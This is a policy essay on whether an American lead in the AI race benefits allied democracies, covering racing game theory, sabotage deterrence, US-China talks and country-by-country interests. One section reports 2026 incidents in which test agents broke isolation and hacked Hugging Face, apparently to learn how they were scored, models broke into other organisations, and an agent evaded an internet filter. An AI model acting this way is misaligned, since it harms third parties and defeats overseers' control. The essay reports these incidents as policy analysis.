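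*Against racing to AGI* defines racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. A racing country avoids rules that would slow its own companies and tries to slow its competitors. These two policies can affect safety differently, because chip controls can lengthen America's lead without making any American company hurry, whereas dropping safety tests lengthens it only by speeding up American companies. An ally can therefore support the controls and oppose dropping the tests, although Beijing may see both as parts of one campaign.

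*'Winning' AI Arms Races* challenges supporters of a race to say what they would do with a lead of a year or two. If America let China catch up, it would have taken the risks of racing for little benefit. If it used the time to make its lead permanent, China would have a strong reason to stop it.

### Why racing might defeat itself

The usual argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions and argues that they make the race extremely dangerous.

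The first danger of the race is war. Nuclear weapons deter an attack only while their owner can strike back. If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear forces, China would have a reason to attack the project to build it before the United States finished. It might use hacking or conventional missiles and hope that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons.

Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack to stop America from winning the race. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then America would have no rival to race. America might hide its progress, but China could watch American electricity use, supply chains and researchers. China might expect to win, but only if the race were so close that America had no time to spare for safety. If Chinese spies can steal the models, America's lead also shrinks, and if they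 can't, China has more reason to attack.

The likely targets include chip factories in Taiwan and American data centres in other allied countries, so allies could be attacked over a project they had no say in.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives some reasons to doubt that such a war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either power attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But AI strength is harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so each side could misjudge the other. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government that saw its rival's AI improving extremely fast might take a similar risk. Even if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, a government that wrongly feared losing its deterrent could be quick to fire in a crisis.

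The next danger is losing control of AI, which would be worst if the system could defeat any army. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely loss of control is, but they argue that it is more likely if AI can give one country a decisive military advantage. For a country to gain that advantage, its AI would have to improve very fast, since slower progress would let others keep up. That speed would also leave less time to develop new ways of controlling it.

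*Against racing to AGI* argues that a race leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI, and to use it in their own work, before a more capable one arrives. Many safety researchers also design tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if a company won't stop when its model fails.

Supporters of racing can reply that safety researchers need strong models to study and work with, so slower AI progress would slow their research too. That is a reasonable point about technical research, but it applies much less to laws and treaties, because better models won't make parliaments and diplomats work ten times faster.

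Katzke and Futerman add that a race would favour fast, secret projects that make a coup easier, so it could damage the democracy that makes an American lead attractive.

These arguments apply best to the race Aschenbrenner describes, in which superintelligence decides everything. An official who mainly wants the world to buy American AI need not accept his military assumption. A race for customers carries less danger of war, but winning it would also bring less, so it justifies less risk.

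Mateusz considers what might happen if America raced for a decisive advantage that it could not achieve. America and China could both end up with much stronger weapons and no way to defeat each other. They might then fight through smaller countries, as the superpowers did in the Cold War. South Korea, where one of those wars began in 1950, would have particular reason to worry.

### Is holding back a realistic choice?

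Even if both countries would be better off without a race, each might still race for fear that the other will. Whether this fear makes a race unavoidable depends on how much each country values the possible outcomes. The table gives three versions of this choice, and higher numbers are better for the country choosing. The numbers are illustrative and can't be compared across rows.

| Version | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
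|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual argument for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| *Against racing to AGI* | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the usual argument, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race although both would prefer that neither did. Katzke and Futerman instead describe a trust dilemma, in which a country does better by racing only if its rival races too. With their numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above one in nine.

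In the numbers given in *Against racing to AGI*, racing scores as high as holding back if the rival holds back, and higher if the rival races, so a country that could not influence its rival would lose nothing by racing. The argument for restraint therefore depends on such influence. If America races, China becomes more likely to race, because it then has more to fear and less reason to expect that both could hold back. The paper takes no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race. China has shown little sign so far of a national AGI programme, which makes American restraint more worth trying, though Beijing might keep such a programme secret.

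An ally should not weigh the risks of the race as America does. If America won alone, it would keep most of the power and share only what it chose, but both countries would suffer from a war or a loss of control over AI. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which America accepts a 10 per cent risk of human extinction to avoid a 20 per cent chance that China builds superintelligence first. A government that considers defeat a total loss could find this reasonable. Most allies already live with another country's military superiority, so they may consider extinction much worse than being the weaker power.

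### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed another way to prevent a race. Each power would threaten to disable any rival project that came close to superintelligence. The attacker would start with secret sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks if necessary, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If both powers believed the threats, neither would try to build superintelligence. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

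*Against racing to AGI* treats deterrence, in which each side threatens to attack the other's AI projects, as a possible but unstable way to gain time. AI might become so good at repairing software flaws that cyberattacks no longer worked, which would leave only missiles. One side might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a forbidden model there. Both governments would also need to believe that superintelligence was close and dangerous, or the threats would seem absurd. Even if deterrence worked for some years, better chips and methods would eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that make good targets.

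An ally that fears being at the mercy of either power might welcome an arrangement that denies both a decisive advantage. But the ally would not control the threats, and some targets could be on its own territory, as with the Amazon data centres that Iran struck in the Gulf.

### Did the American lead buy time in 2026?

Supporters of a large lead say it would let America slow down when danger appeared. Several serious accidents at American companies in 2026 tested this claim.

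In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models shared by developers around the world. METR, an AI-testing non-profit, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to find out how OpenAI scored the test. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to gain reward. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April.

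Both companies then slowed some of their work. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its outside cyber tests and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got round an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

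These pauses are some evidence that a lead helps. A two-week pause uses up less than a tenth of a six-to-eight-month lead, and a company with a competitor two weeks behind might not have paused. Anthropic openly linked pausing to having a lead in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

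But both companies slowed down only after their models had broken into other people's systems, and the industry never stopped as a whole. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced a new frontier model on 30 September. Each American leader's closest competitors were other American companies, so a longer lead over China would have done little to reduce the competitive pressure.

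In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for a slower pace. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate internationally. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised OpenAI would accept evaluators too, while Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Trump rejected new guardrails and said America would not be "putting on brakes". At the end of the month he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

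*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* identifies a weakness in Aschenbrenner's plan, which assumes that Washington would want to spend its lead on safety. The Trump administration instead cites the danger of losing ground as a reason not to regulate. If officials think that way with a six-month lead, they may well think the same way with an 18-month lead.

America could probably be more cautious than it has been without losing its lead. Even with a seven-month lead, a compulsory month of testing before each release would leave it six months ahead. The delays need not add up, because companies could keep developing the next model while outsiders tested the last one. An ally worried about accidents would probably benefit more from a rule that made every American company stop after a failed test than from a few extra months of American lead.

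### Would Beijing slow down sooner?

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the political scientist Victor Shih suggested that the Chinese Communist Party's fear of losing power would make it cautious about very powerful AI. The party tolerates no rival organisation, so it has good reason to fear a machine that might escape its authority. If Shih is right, the concern for control that makes Beijing repressive could also make it quicker to stop a dangerous system.

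Beijing has put control before growth before. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling its shares to the public, two days before what would have been the largest such sale in history. More recently, the government told AI companies to hold off on buying Nvidia's H200 chips, and it has publicised court rulings that protect workers whose employers want to replace them with AI. These cases show that Beijing will accept economic costs, but none of them involved an AI system that had escaped control.

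The safety record of Chinese AI companies is less encouraging. CAISI found DeepSeek's models far easier to misuse than American ones, though the danger there comes mainly from users, not from AI acting on its own. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI, graded eight companies on safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C or C+, while the three Chinese companies received a D or slightly lower, about the same as the American companies xAI and Meta. The accidents described above all happened at American companies, but this doesn't show that Chinese companies are more careful, because the American ones have stronger models and may disclose more.

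A government can stop a dangerous system only if it finds out about it in time. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness that turned out to be Covid-19. An engineer at a Chinese AI company might hesitate to report a problem for fear of similar treatment. So although Beijing might act more forcefully than Washington once it recognised a danger, it might recognise the danger later. It might also become less cautious if it believed that America was about to win the race.

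### What an ally gains and risks

An ally could weigh these arguments with a rough calculation. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that it expects a loss of 12 under an American lead and 48 under a Chinese one. Racing makes an American lead 20 percentage points likelier and a Chinese one 20 points less likely. The ally gains

0.20 × (48 − 12) = 7.2.

Suppose racing also raises the risk of a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a loss of control, in which the ally would lose a further 1,000. If the risk rose by 0.72 percentage points, the expected loss would be 0.0072 × 1,000 = 7.2, which would cancel the gain.

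| Rise in the chance of an American lead | Gain to the ally | Added risk that cancels it, if catastrophe costs 1,000 | The same, if it costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 7.2 | 0.72 points | 3.6 points |
| 10 points | 3.6 | 0.36 points | 1.8 points |
| 5 points | 1.8 | 0.18 points | 0.9 points |

Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe to within one percentage point, so the calculation can't settle the argument. But it does show that a policy that barely raises the chance of an American lead justifies very little extra risk. A policy could also reduce the risk, if it lengthened the lead and America used the extra time for safety. The ally would then benefit from both the lead and the lower risk.

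The blogger niplav built a fuller model and found, to his own surprise, that racing came out ahead. In *An AI race with China can be better than not racing*, he used the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and averages the results. He valued human extinction at 0 and a future in which an international project safely builds the first transformative AI at 1. His average inputs were:

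| Who builds it first | Risk of catastrophe | Value if there is no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| America, after a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 |
| China, after America declines to race | 15% | 0.85 |
| An international project | 2% | 1.00 |

Racing scored about 0.75 on average and not racing about 0.72. Based on the averages in the table, an American victory is worth 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86, a Chinese victory after a race is worth 0.64, and a Chinese victory without one is worth 0.72. Racing's score therefore implies that America wins about 53 per cent of the races.

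The assumption that matters most is that China always comes first if America declines to race. America is ahead now, so it might go more carefully and still win. If a careful America came first half the time, with a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe and the same value of 0.95, not racing would score about 0.81 and beat racing. The risk in an American race matters a great deal too. Raising it from 10 to about 16 per cent, with everything else unchanged, is enough to cancel racing's advantage. (niplav's own estimate of the risk is about 55 per cent, but a higher general risk would presumably make the alternatives worse as well.)

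Another correction would strengthen the case for racing. The model draws the American and Chinese dates independently, which is why America often loses despite starting a year ahead. A reader suggested setting China's date about a year after America's, with a typical variation of a year either way. America would then win about 84 per cent of the races, and racing would score about 0.82. Other readers objected that extra safety effort achieves little in the model, which also leaves out how each country responds to the other.

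In the model, extinction is also only five times as bad as a safe Chinese victory after a race, measured by how far each falls short of the best outcome. In the ally's calculation above, catastrophe is about 21 times as bad as a Chinese lead. An ally that accepted niplav's lower ratio would accept more risk of catastrophe to prevent a Chinese lead.

An international project could change the answer. niplav reports that trying to arrange one is better than racing if the attempt has at least a 20 per cent chance of success, but he tested only 10 and 20 per cent. With his average inputs, the two options are equally good when the chance is about 12 per cent. A government that sees a 14 per cent chance of agreement with China should prefer to try, if it accepts the rest of his model.

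### A limit that America and China negotiate

A limit on both countries' AI would need a way to detect cheating. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy, conditions under which inspections have historically worked best. But companies now build their strongest models for ordinary customers, so inspectors might struggle to tell a forbidden project from a commercial one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that better methods may eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A limit might therefore hold for only some years, but that could be enough time to make important progress on safety.

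The two countries could also share safety methods without agreeing on a limit. During the Cold War, America told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. America was safer with a rival that was less likely to launch one by accident. Likewise, neither America nor China benefits if the other loses control of its AI.

The United States and China have begun talks on AI but are far from agreeing on a limit. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China-US AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November, the month of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada and Taiwan (as "Chinese Taipei") belong to APEC, but Britain and the EU countries do not, and membership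 doesn't give an ally an automatic place in talks between Washington and Beijing.

An incident channel could be useful even without much trust. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have mistaken the accident for an American attack, and a quick message from Washington could have prevented retaliation. But if they had broken into a Dutch port, the Dutch government would have learned nothing from a channel between Washington and Beijing.

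Allies have feared before that a superpower would bargain over their safety without them. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. Western European governments relied on American nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet armies, and Reagan had not consulted them about giving those weapons up. Margaret Thatcher flew to Camp David the next month and obtained a public statement that NATO would keep relying on nuclear deterrence.

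An AI agreement could worry allies in similar ways. Washington might offer China better chips, or weaker support for Taiwan, in return for limits on Chinese models. The two governments might restrict open-weight models, which are many allies' best alternative to American ones. They might also bar other countries from building frontier AI while keeping their own, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their weapons while the other members promised not to acquire any.

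Most allies accepted that treaty because they preferred unequal rules to a world with many more nuclear powers, and they might accept unequal rules on AI for the same reason. A limit that worked would protect them from accidents and from either side gaining a decisive advantage, even if they had no part in writing it. But they would need a way to check that it was working, since an ally that gave up its own frontier AI could be in serious danger if either power secretly kept developing it.

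## Why the answer differs from one ally to another

If America and China agreed to limit AI, Taiwan's government would first want to know what Washington had conceded on Taiwan, while Denmark's might welcome any rule that restrained the United States. Allies also differ in bargaining power. Winter-Levy and his co-authors distinguish middle powers that are deeply embedded in the AI supply chain from those that mainly feel its effects.

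A large Chinese lead in AI would probably be the worst outcome for nearly every ally. But because America is ahead now, an ally can have more reason to worry about an outcome that is less bad but more likely.

### Taiwan, Japan and South Korea

Safety from attack matters most to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China claims Taiwan, disputes islands with Japan and has a defence treaty with North Korea. Japan hosts more than 50,000 American troops and South Korea about 28,500, and both have defence treaties with Washington. Taiwan has no such treaty. A 1979 American law provides for arms sales to Taiwan but does not commit the United States to fight for it.

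All three should fear a Chinese lead most. For Taiwan even a short one could be dangerous, if Beijing expected to lose it.

Taiwan's chip industry gives America a reason to protect it, but that reason could weaken if more chips are made in America. In March 2025 TSMC promised to invest another $100 billion in Arizona. That September Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, proposed splitting chip production evenly between the two countries, which Taiwan's government refused. It is in Taiwan's interest for America to stay ahead of China but still need factories in Taiwan.

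American protection has also become more expensive. In 2025 Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, and South Korea $350 billion, in return for lower tariffs. Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory makers, have large factories in China and need American permission to send equipment there. For 2026 the United States replaced their standing permission with an annual one. If it lengthens its lead by tightening such controls, South Korean companies will bear some of the cost, and their government can't easily refuse because it fears its neighbours.

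The answer would change for an ally if Washington traded away part of that ally's defence, for example by promising Beijing to reduce American support for Taiwan. An American lead in AI, however large, would then do much less for the ally's safety.

### Denmark and Canada

In December 2025 Denmark's military intelligence service wrote that the United States was using economic power to enforce its will and no longer ruled out military force, even against allies. President Trump wanted control of Greenland, a self-governing territory of the Danish kingdom, and declined to rule out force. Wass, Sjolin and Wienberg report in *Denmark sees ‘fundamental disagreement’ with U.S. on Greenland* that the Danish and Greenlandic foreign ministers met Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio in Washington in January and came away with a "fundamental disagreement". Sweden, Germany and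 Britain agreed to send small numbers of soldiers to Greenland to join a Danish exercise.

Trump then threatened tariffs on eight European countries, including Germany, France, the Netherlands and Britain. He dropped the threat at Davos after talks with NATO's secretary general (Drozdiak and McBride, 2026, *US, Denmark begin discussions over Greenland deal to assuage Trump*).

The three governments signed an agreement on 22 September. The text, published by Denmark's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, reaffirms Danish sovereignty. It lets America expand its base at Pituffik and open new ones at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig. America can also propose further bases, but the governments must agree on the details, and any dispute that officials can't settle within 90 days goes to ministers.

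The Greenland military deal has no expiry date, and an independent Greenland would have to stay in NATO and take on the same obligations, according to *Trump secures Greenland military deal* (Percival, 2026). The deal also gives Washington a say over sensitive foreign investments, including those in critical infrastructure and mining, so it may cover data centres.

Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions (The Korea Times' *Greenland approves security deal with Denmark and US* (2026)). Denmark's parliament approved it on 19 November by 109 votes to none, according to Hindustan Times' *Denmark's parliament unanimously ratifies Greenland security deal with US*, which adds that Trump has claimed America now "owns" Greenland. That claim is false, but Denmark had argued in January that a 1951 treaty already gave America all the military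 access it needed, so the threats seem to have won America permanent rights that Denmark had seen no need to grant.

The United States and Canada have not resolved their dispute. ABC News' *Canada calls for US and Mexico free trade agreement to be renewed* (2026) reported that in June Trump revived his talk of making Canada the 51st state. In July his administration declined to renew the North American trade pact, which will expire within about a decade unless its three members agree to extend it. Talks between Ottawa and Washington collapsed on 21 August, and American duties of 50 per cent on a range of Canadian goods began the next day.

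The American negotiator, Jamieson Greer, says Canada walked away from a nearly finished deal. Prime Minister Mark Carney says Washington made late demands that would restrict Canada's trade deals with other countries and weaken its protections for language and culture, according to Head Topics' *LeBlanc updates advisory committee on Canada-U.S. trade talks after midterm elections*. If Carney is right, the dispute concerns both Canada's exports and its freedom to govern itself.

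Carney and Trump met in Shenzhen on 18 November and agreed to keep talking. They had signed nothing by 2 December, and Trump says duties on Canadian cars, trucks, parts and steel will rise to 50 per cent on 1 January, according to The Rio Times' *US-Canada Tariff Talks Face a 50% Deadline* (2026). Canada retaliated in September but has little leverage, since 72 per cent of its goods exports went to the United States in 2025 (Financial Express' *What is holding up US-Canada trade deal*). The Democrats' election victory helps Canada only a little. Head Topics' *Canadian trade negotiators urge near-term deal with Trump, warn time running short* reports that Canadian officials do not expect it to limit Trump's tariff powers and advised against waiting for him to leave office.

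Self-government matters most for both countries, and a large American lead is the outcome to fear. There is no public sign that Washington has threatened their access to AI in either dispute, but a large lead would make such a threat much stronger.

Neither country would be better off under a Chinese lead. In December 2018 Canada was drawn into a dispute between the two powers when it arrested a Huawei executive at America's request. China detained two Canadians in response days later and held them for almost three years.

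An American lead would worry Canada much less if a trade deal with the United States left it free to sign deals with other countries. Denmark will learn more the first time it or Greenland refuses a base that Washington wants. If America accepts the refusal, Denmark will have reason to trust what the agreement says about sovereignty.

### Germany, France and the Netherlands

Germany, the Netherlands and France have more industry to lose. Manufacturing provides about a fifth of Germany's output, the Netherlands has ASML, and France has Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of AI models. All three rely on American software, but their military dependence on the United States varies more. France has its own nuclear weapons and builds its own fighter aircraft, Germany has ordered 35 American F-35s, and the Dutch air force flies no fighter other than the F-35.

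For manufacturing countries such as Germany, what probably matters most is their share of the wealth from AI. AI could make their factories more valuable, or its supplier could take much of the profit. A large American lead is therefore the most likely danger, because it would leave them fewer suppliers to bargain with. But German companies also compete directly with Chinese ones in cars and machinery, so a Chinese lead in robots could hurt them even if America had the best language models. A narrow American lead, with strong competitors close behind, would suit these countries best.

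Germany's most senior general has warned that Russia may be able to attack NATO by 2029. If an attack seemed close, and especially if China was helping Russia with AI, safety would matter more than industrial profits. Germany and the Netherlands would then have good reason to prefer a larger American lead and accept depending on the United States. So would France, though its need would be less urgent.

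### Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia have shared signals intelligence with the United States since the 1940s and 1950s, through what is now the Five Eyes group, which also includes Canada and New Zealand. In the AUKUS pact of 2021, the three countries agreed to cooperate on nuclear-powered submarines for Australia and on military technology, including AI. Britain also had one of the earliest chances to test Mythos.

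For Britain and Australia, access to frontier models matters most, particularly for defence. If American agencies start to analyse intelligence with models that British and Australian agencies can't use, the three countries will find it harder to work together. Both allies have more to fear from a Chinese lead than an American one, because their forces depend on American systems that they couldn't easily replace. The worry is more immediate for Australia, because Chinese warships sailed around much of its coast in early 2025 and held live-fire exercises in the Tasman Sea.

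A larger American lead would have an uncertain effect on allies' access to American models, because it would make early access more valuable but also give Washington more reason to keep its best models to itself. AUKUS already puts American needs first by requiring the president to certify, before America sells Australia a submarine, that the sale will not weaken the American navy's undersea forces. Australia does have something to offer in return, including the joint intelligence base at Pine Gap.

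The next restricted model will show how much Britain and Australia benefit from their closeness to the United States. If their agencies lose access while American ones keep it, the two countries will be in much the same position as Germany and France, but with less industry to bargain with.

### What the public thinks

The best recent comparison comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that interviewed 42,151 adults in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May 2026. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports the percentage of people who called the United States a "very" or "somewhat" reliable partner to their country. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) compares the percentages who view the two powers favourably.

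| Country | US a reliable partner, 2022 | US a reliable partner, 2026 | Favourable to US, 2026 | Favourable to China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 76 | 59 | 50 | 11 |
| South Korea | 83 | 57 | 45 | 28 |
| Canada | 83 | 35 | 33 | 44 |
| Germany | 83 | 39 | 27 | 33 |
| France | 62 | 27 | 27 | 36 |
| Netherlands | 88 | 41 | 25 | 34 |
| Britain | 82 | 49 | 41 | 46 |
| Australia | 79 | 37 | 24 | 31 |

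Trust in America fell in all eight countries but held up best in Japan and South Korea, which have the most to fear from China. In Britain, the gap between trust in America and trust in China is probably too small to mean much. Pew did not survey Taiwan or Denmark, and it finished its survey before Washington cut off Mythos in June.

Liking China more than America does not mean wanting China to lead. Only 9 per cent of Germans and 11 per cent of Australians told Pew that the Chinese government respects its people's personal freedoms, compared with 34 and 33 per cent for the American government. Pew Research Center's *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026) also reports lasting worries about territorial conflict and Chinese interference abroad. It attributes China's new advantage mainly to worsening opinions of America.

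The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, polled nearly 20,000 people in 15 European countries for a report published in June 2026. Only 11 per cent considered America an ally, while half called it a "necessary partner" and a quarter a rival or adversary, according to CBS News' *Just 1 in 10 Europeans now view the U.S. as an ally*. The Local (2026) reported that the share calling it a rival or adversary was higher in Denmark and France.

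The wording probably makes that 11 per cent look worse than it is. In an earlier ECFR poll, described in *The European archipelago*, the full answer was "an ally that shares our interests and values". A Dane who wanted American protection but disliked American values might well have chosen "necessary partner". Even in November 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, only 22 per cent of Europeans called America an ally.

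ECFR's *How Trump is making China great again* found that Ukraine and South Korea were the only places surveyed where a majority saw China as a rival or adversary. The South Korean majority was 51 per cent, according to the Italian outlet Decode39.

People can distrust the United States and still want an alliance with it. In a Lowy Institute poll of about 2,100 Australians in March 2025, only 36 per cent trusted the United States to act responsibly, 20 points fewer than a year earlier, but 80 per cent thought the alliance important to Australia's security. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026), a German foundation, found in March that 73 per cent of EU citizens wanted the Union to "go its own way", yet respondents still named the United States most often as the EU's most important ally.

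### A president's ratings and a lasting lead

These surveys measure a reaction to one president, while a lead in AI could outlast several. Wike and colleagues report the share of Germans who thought America considered the interests of countries like theirs. It was 27 per cent in 2007 under George W. Bush, 54 per cent in 2009 under Barack Obama, 19 per cent in 2018 under Trump, 60 per cent in 2023 under Biden and 23 per cent in 2026. The 2023 figure was a very poor guide to German opinion in 2026, and the 2026 figure could be as poor a guide to 2030.

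Opinions of America have also become more closely tied to opinions of its president. Pew Research Center's *In Trump's second term, international views of U.S. are increasingly linked* gives the correlation between people's opinion of the country and their confidence in its president, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The median across 23 countries rose from 0.34 in 2024 to 0.55 in 2026. In Canada, the correlation rose from −0.10 to 0.70.

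Many Europeans seem to make the same distinction. *Home Alone* (Kobzová and Zerka, 2026) found that they do not expect a permanent break with America.

Public opinion still limits what allied governments can do. A Canadian prime minister would find it hard to persuade voters to accept a deal that tied the country more closely to American AI when only a third of them like America. But a poll can't show whether the next American administration will share its models, and none of these poll questions was about who should lead in AI.

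### The groups compared

The table compares a large American lead with a narrow one because most allied decisions affect the size of that lead. The entries are rough judgements. The effect on protection from accidents is unclear for every group, because it depends on whether America would use the extra time from a large lead to make AI safer.

| Group | Safety from attack | Frontier access | Self-government | Share of wealth | Protection from accidents |
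|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, Japan, South Korea | Better, if America still needs their chips | Worse | Worse | Unclear | Unclear |
| Denmark, Canada | Unclear | Worse | Much worse | Worse | Unclear |
| Germany, France, Netherlands | Slightly better | Worse | Worse | Much worse | Unclear |
| Britain, Australia | Better | Unclear | Worse | Worse | Unclear |

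## What allied democracies can do to make a lead serve them

Most allies have little control over who leads in AI, but more over what they offer the leader, what they could withhold from it and how long they could manage without its models. Anton Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment, thinks that a country without frontier AI will by default bear most of the risks and receive few of the benefits. Several strategies might improve on that, though some would demand far more of a country than others.

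### Joining allied industry to American AI

Leicht would prefer allies to focus on work that AI companies cannot do with software alone. For example, a model may propose a cancer drug, but someone still has to test it and build a plant to make it. An ally would pick industries in which its companies are hard to replace, modernise them to work well with AI, and link them closely to American developers.

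In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht describes a robot factory that uses an American model. The model suggests a better way to make a part, the factory tries it, and sensors send back the results so the model can improve on it. The factory needs machines it can rearrange quickly, workers skilled enough to make the changes, and laws that let the data reach the developer. Without these, an American company may find it easier to buy the designs and build a new factory at home. Owners may also sell too cheaply, because foreign buyers understand sooner what a factory will be worth once AI improves. Leicht therefore wants governments to screen foreign purchases, including any by Prometheus, Jeff Bezos's new company.

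Some of the difficulties are social. Leicht wants workers to move more easily between jobs as AI takes over tasks, with compensation for those who lose out, and he admits that this is politically risky. But he argues in *Forging a Pax Silica* that the strategy is easier to sell to voters than an expensive attempt at independence, because it asks allies to do what they are already good at. That suits Germany, Japan and South Korea, but it offers less to a country that relies mainly on office services, which AI may take over. Tourism wouldn't make up for the loss, since it rarely provides more than a tenth of output even in countries famous for it.

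### Data-centre sites in return for access

American AI companies are short of computing power to run their models. An ally can offer land, a grid connection and quick permits for a data centre that an American company pays for. In return, the company would promise in writing to sell its models in the ally's country whenever it sells them to American businesses. Leicht thinks an attractive offer would be a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years. That much capacity, running all year, would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity, roughly a quarter of Denmark's annual consumption.

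He would make the deal with companies, because Washington tends to bring unrelated disputes into negotiations, as it did with British food standards. A company with a large data centre abroad would also have reason to lobby for an exception if Washington planned to restrict exports. Forethought recommends the same exchange and adds that allies could buy shares in AI companies in return for guarantees.

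The promise would cover ordinary business use. For defence work, or for restricted models like Mythos, Leicht expects Washington to require strict security standards and checks for ties to China. He knows of no existing deal that guarantees frontier access. The United Arab Emirates had trouble just getting permission to import the chips, and OpenAI has partly withdrawn from a planned data centre in Norway, which Microsoft has taken over.

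### Is integration dependence under another name?

EuroStack, a European campaign that the competition economist Cristina Caffarra helped to found, objects to such bargains. EuroStack argues that inviting American cloud companies to build in Europe would entrench their dominance. Because the best American models come bundled with those companies' clouds, each office that adopts one will find it harder to move to a European cloud. EuroStack also doubts that anyone could enforce a promise of access against an order from the American government. It says Europeans have the money and technology to build data centres themselves, but so far too little demand to fill them. (Many of its supporters are European technology companies, which would gain from that demand.)

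Leicht expects a contract to give companies a reason to argue for their foreign customers, but he does not claim it would bind Washington. The June cut-off is mixed evidence. Anthropic already had many foreign customers, and that did not prevent the order. Leicht calls the episode a "red herring" because Americans lost Fable too, so a promise of equal treatment would not have been broken. That is true of Fable, but about 100 American organisations got Mythos back days before anyone abroad.

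He also accepts that cutting off an ally would harm America much less than the ally could harm it in return. His better argument is that refusing integration would not end the dependence. EuroStack concedes that Europe will not produce a challenger to the American frontier models, but replies that many industrial uses don't need a frontier model. That is probably true of a camera that checks car parts, but a team defending a power grid against attackers with frontier models does need one, and EuroStack suggests no other source.

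EuroStack is more convincing on cloud services. An ally could buy access to American models but keep its data and other software with different suppliers, so that if it lost the model, it would still have the rest.

### Threatening to turn to China

Forethought thinks allies need a way to penalize Washington if it refuses them access. It argues that they should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking machines to China in exchange for the use of Chinese frontier AI. Forethought admits this is far outside what governments now consider, but it sees no other alternative to depending on American goodwill because it does not expect allies to catch up by building their own frontier models.

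Washington might well doubt the threat. If they carried it out, Japan and Taiwan would strengthen the country they most fear, and European governments would help a partner of Russia. Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* reports the view in Tokyo that only America can deter China. Washington could also obstruct the sale of the Dutch machines because they contain American components, and Chinese models are some months behind American ones. Carrying out the threat would also make a Chinese lead more likely, which most allies have most reason to avoid.

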